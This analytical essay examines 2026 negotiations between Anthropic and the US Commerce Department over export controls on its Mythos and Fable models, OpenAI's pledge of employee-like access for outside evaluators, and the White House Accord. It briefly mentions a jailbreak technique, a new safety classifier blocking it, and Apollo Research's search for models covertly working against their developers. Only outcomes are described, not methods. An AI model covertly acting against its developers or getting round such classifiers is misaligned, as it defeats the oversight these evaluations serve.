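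One of Axios' sources denied that Brown had replaced Amodei, saying that Amodei stayed involved throughout and that Brown became more prominent because he could go through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also took on a larger role. The accounts are mostly consistent if Brown ran the meetings while Amodei kept the final say. Amodei was certainly still active early on. Herrera and Nolan report that he spent the first weekend on the phone trying to get the order reversed, and on 17 June he attended a discussion with Trump at the G7 summit in France.

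Brown had very little formal authority over a release. He was not a director, and the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief compute officer no part in approving models. He could make promises for Anthropic because the company had sent him to do so. Under agency law, that would probably have been enough for ordinary commitments. Lutnick evidently accepted him as the company's representative. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that when Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos again on 26 June, he addressed the letter to Brown.

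On 30 June, Anthropic published the commitments in its own name, so any remaining doubt about Brown's authority no longer mattered. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on malicious use before publication, and set aside computing power for government testing. Commerce could enforce these commitments without going to court, by reimposing the controls.

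The two sides described the bargain somewhat differently. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic's list includes testing before a release but does not give the government a right to approve one. Semafor nevertheless called the letter the beginning of a system that gives the government control over releases, and Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* complained that the terms remained largely a mystery. At Anthropic's next major launch, officials could again believe they have a right of approval that the company thinks it never gave them, as may have happened with the list of 111 organisations.

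### Why Commerce lifted the order

| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | Commerce issues the order |
| 13–14 | Brown speaks to Lutnick and Cairncross, and Anthropic's technical staff travel to Washington |
| 16 | The first round of talks ends without a deal |
| 17 | Amodei and Trump attend the same G7 discussion |
| 19 | Trump says that Anthropic is no longer a threat |
| 26 | Lutnick restores Mythos for approved organisations |
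| 30 | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |

The technical changes are the best-supported explanation for the settlement. In the first days of the dispute, an official told the Washington Post that the administration wanted Anthropic to meet two conditions, which were to account for everyone who had received Mythos and to make Fable harder to jailbreak. The government then relented in two steps that match these conditions fairly well. It restored Mythos for a list of named organisations, and four days later it released Fable, which by then had a new safety classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests).

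Anthropic also had to do more than it first offered. A US official told Axios that the company arrived in Washington wanting to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, found its changes inadequate. Anthropic made more, and the heads of the agencies gradually approved them. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. To reach the agreement, the company accepted that the classifier would also wrongly flag more harmless requests from programmers.

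Anthropic's own tests give some reason to doubt that the fix was decisive. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If those results are right, blocking the technique in Fable did little to reduce the danger, and officials may have wanted a fix mainly to justify changing their minds. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and the US official said the government had run its own tests. But a group of cybersecurity experts made much the same point in an open letter two days after the order.

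Personal relations may have mattered too. Fortune (2026) reports that anonymous officials repeatedly portrayed Amodei as arrogant and aloof, which Anthropic disputed, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called him "an ideological lunatic" in April. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the warning for the loss of trust. Officials who felt this way would presumably have found it easier to make a concession to Brown.

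The dates, however, do not support giving Brown most of the credit. He was already talking to Lutnick before the first round of talks failed, and Trump had warmed to Amodei by 19 June, a week before the government conceded anything. According to Business Pundit's *Last week Anthropic was a national security threat*, Trump told Axios that Anthropic had perhaps been a threat a week earlier but no longer was. He called Amodei "nice" and "smart" and said he had responded quickly and responsibly. Business Pundit concludes that a relationship, not a written finding, determined the outcome. But Fable stayed offline for eleven days after the interview, so the president's goodwill was not enough either.

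The talks succeeded after Brown became prominent, but this is also weak evidence that he made the difference. Suppose a settlement within three weeks was 90% likely if his presence mattered and 80% likely if only the fix mattered. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability that Brown mattered from 50% to just 53%.

The effect of Brown's standing as a founder is harder to assess. Officials may have trusted his promises more because a founder is unlikely to be overruled by his own company, but there is no direct evidence that they reasoned this way. A senior engineer with Amodei's clear support might have done as well. Brown's technical knowledge seems to have mattered more than his rank, since the people he had to satisfy included specialists at CAISI and the NSA.

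Lutnick also needed other agencies to agree, which made them his ratifiers in the terms of Putnam's two-level games. Bloomberg's sources said on 26 June that the restrictions could end once officials across the administration approved, so persuading Lutnick was only part of Brown's task. The technical fix gave those other officials a reason to agree that did not depend on liking anyone at Anthropic.

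Lutnick had his own reasons to want a deal. One official told the Washington Post in mid-June that Lutnick was presenting himself as a friend of Anthropic who wanted to save an innovative American company. Allied governments were also complaining about their dependence on decisions in Washington. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026), which could mean a better classifier, a more cooperative company or both.

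OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions with the government about GPT-5.6, but a source told Axios that the company did not know what was happening in Anthropic's talks. The two labs were negotiating with some of the same officials over similar questions, but each had to find out separately whose approval mattered.

### "We trust Anthropic"

On 1 September, an Axios journalist asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied, and added that the company had done what the government asked. He ended his answer with "So the answer is: Yes," according to Axios' *Lutnick*.

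Lutnick ended his reply with a yes, and the reason he gave was about what the company had done. The reply may still have been a snub to Amodei. The next day, Lutnick introduced Brown to a room of ministers at a G20 meeting, and Brown praised a post by Trump in favour of data centres. But because Lutnick can reimpose controls on the company, he may not care much which of its executives he trusts.

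Trusting a company still requires some idea of who will decide what it does next, and Brown's friendly remarks were a poor guide to the chief executive's next move. On 12 September, ten days after Brown's appearance, Amodei published an essay calling for government regulation and slower development of the most advanced systems. Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*, a Bloomberg report, said the essay had revived tensions between Anthropic and the administration.

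Three days after the essay appeared, Brown spoke by video with Lutnick and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A Defense Department official said afterwards that the department's position on Anthropic had not changed. By then Brown was the company's public face in Washington, but Amodei still set out its views on policy. This division of labour may have been sensible, because it let the company support regulation in public while a calmer colleague kept the meetings going. It also means that officials who deal mostly with Brown can easily mistake his manner for the company's policy, just as the diplomats Jervis described mistook a foreign ministry for the whole government.

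### What Amodei and Altman promised in September

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed that labs admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). In his post, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems.

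The promise about pace was too vague to break, because neither Amodei nor Altman gave a date, a length of delay or a limit on training. Amodei wanted regulation afterwards, while Altman argued at a conference on 15 September that companies would pace the technology safely without it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but it attributed the decision to the model's behaviour, so the pledge may not have influenced it.

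The pledge on evaluators was much easier to check, because outsiders can compare an evaluator's access with an employee's. Management ordinarily decides whether outsiders can see internal systems, and nothing suggests that Altman needed his board's approval. At least some of his staff took him at his word. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were discussing this at all when Altman had already promised far more, and, as thezvi quotes him, "Nobody had a good answer".

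### Why OpenAI's evaluators got less

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

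Critics of the programme mostly compare it with what an employee could do, such as read the company's Slack messages and talk freely to colleagues. NPR reports that under Apollo's terms, if an employee outside the approved group contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about management would probably hesitate to start such a conversation, especially after the October dismissals. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode called METR's assignment "extremely narrow", though he thought the agreements were reasonable as a first step.

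OpenAI pointed to the lack of accepted standards and also defended the access it gave assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides can be right, because an assessor may see a secret training run that most employees never see and still not know what those employees are saying to one another about it.

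**Lack of authority** would explain Balesni's story well. Altman could order his staff to give access, but lawyers and security specialists would have to turn the order into contracts, and they knew more than he did about what might go wrong. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he would have had the formal authority and they would have had much of the real authority. But he had nine weeks to overrule them, which weakens this explanation. On the day OpenAI announced the programme, he told a conference that outside opinions on safety would become increasingly important. He almost certainly knew about the programme, although he may not have known its detailed terms.

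The way OpenAI presented the agreements is consistent with a change of mind. The company linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. thezvi reads the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating to an easier standard, though he hopes to be wrong. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed employees, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak knew the subject well but was in a dispute with his former employer.

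OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase. It plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027 and has provisionally agreed with METR on a broader review of its monitoring. Starting with small projects would be reasonable, since Slack contains private messages, legal advice and commercial secrets, and an assessor may also work for OpenAI's competitors. But OpenAI has not promised assessors employee-like access at any later stage. If the next agreements include Slack and unsupervised interviews, the critics will have judged too soon.

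Altman may also have meant less than his critics understood. A new engineer at a large company usually can't open every file, and "employee-like" could describe a desk, a laptop and access to selected tools. But almost any employee can talk to colleagues without asking the company first, so even this reading does not fit Apollo's terms very well.

It seems more likely that Altman retreated or worded his promise loosely than that he could not get his way at OpenAI. Outsiders probably mistook a social media post for settled policy rather than overestimating his power there.

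It is unclear how far Anthropic has carried out its commitment. NPR mentions a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development, apparently as an example of what outside evaluators can reveal, but does not identify the evaluators or describe their access. Anthropic made its pledge first, but that does not show that it has kept it any better than OpenAI. Comparing them fairly would require the same details from both companies, such as whether evaluators can read internal messages and who may speak to them.

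### Whether competition law limits such promises

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hostile to agreements to produce less. Good intentions do not necessarily protect an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

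Amodei can therefore decide on his own to delay an Anthropic model, but he would take a legal risk if he and Altman agreed to each hold one back for three months. Public statements that happen to match are safer, since the law requires an agreement. It can be hard to tell the two apart when the companies are also talking privately. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Such talks are lawful in themselves, but a regulator who suspected a pact would want to know what the participants said about launch dates.

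This gives the two chief executives a respectable reason for keeping their promises about pace vague, but it does not explain the dispute over evaluators. Letting an assessor read internal messages does not reduce any lab's output or fix prices, so OpenAI could give employee-like access now without consulting a rival. The law does give OpenAI some reason to stop assessors from passing its commercial plans to other labs, but confidentiality terms can deal with that.

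### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the latter on behalf of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, which Trump seemed to understand when he called it "morally binding".

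The three promises require different kinds of authority. A chief executive can tighten internal controls herself and can normally hire an outside firm to check them, but only the board can create a board committee. A chief executive who promised a committee by signing the Accord was therefore promising what other people would do, unless the board had agreed beforehand or already had a suitable committee.

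Whether any board ratified the Accord is unclear, and this matters more at some companies than at others. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, although it belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. Anthropic had a safety and risk committee with two members. Both companies could perhaps meet the Accord's promise about such a committee without a vote, depending on what the committee is required to do. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI could easily get board approval if they wanted it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has controlling founders, but they do not run it day to day, so whoever signed for Google would have had more people to consult.

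The promise of an external auditor has already raised the question of what counts as an audit. According to ITPro, OpenAI wrote that its November assessments support its commitments under the Accord, which it described as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". thezvi finds this plausible. But an auditor usually checks whether an organisation follows its own rules, and none of the four assignments covers that. The assessments may count towards OpenAI's commitment, but they do not look like a complete audit.

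The events of the following two months can be explained without assuming that the signatories lacked authority. Trump had rejected new rules two weeks before the signing, and the companies had an interest in an arrangement that might keep legislators satisfied. A chief executive who expects no penalty for moving slowly has little reason to seek her board's approval in advance. The government gave up nothing in return that it would need to take back if a company failed to act, whereas in June it had lifted an order that it could reimpose.

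A committee's charter would be the most useful document for an official who wants to know whether the promise about boards was carried out. It would show whether the directors had acted, and whether they had given the committee the power to stop a release or only a duty to receive reports.
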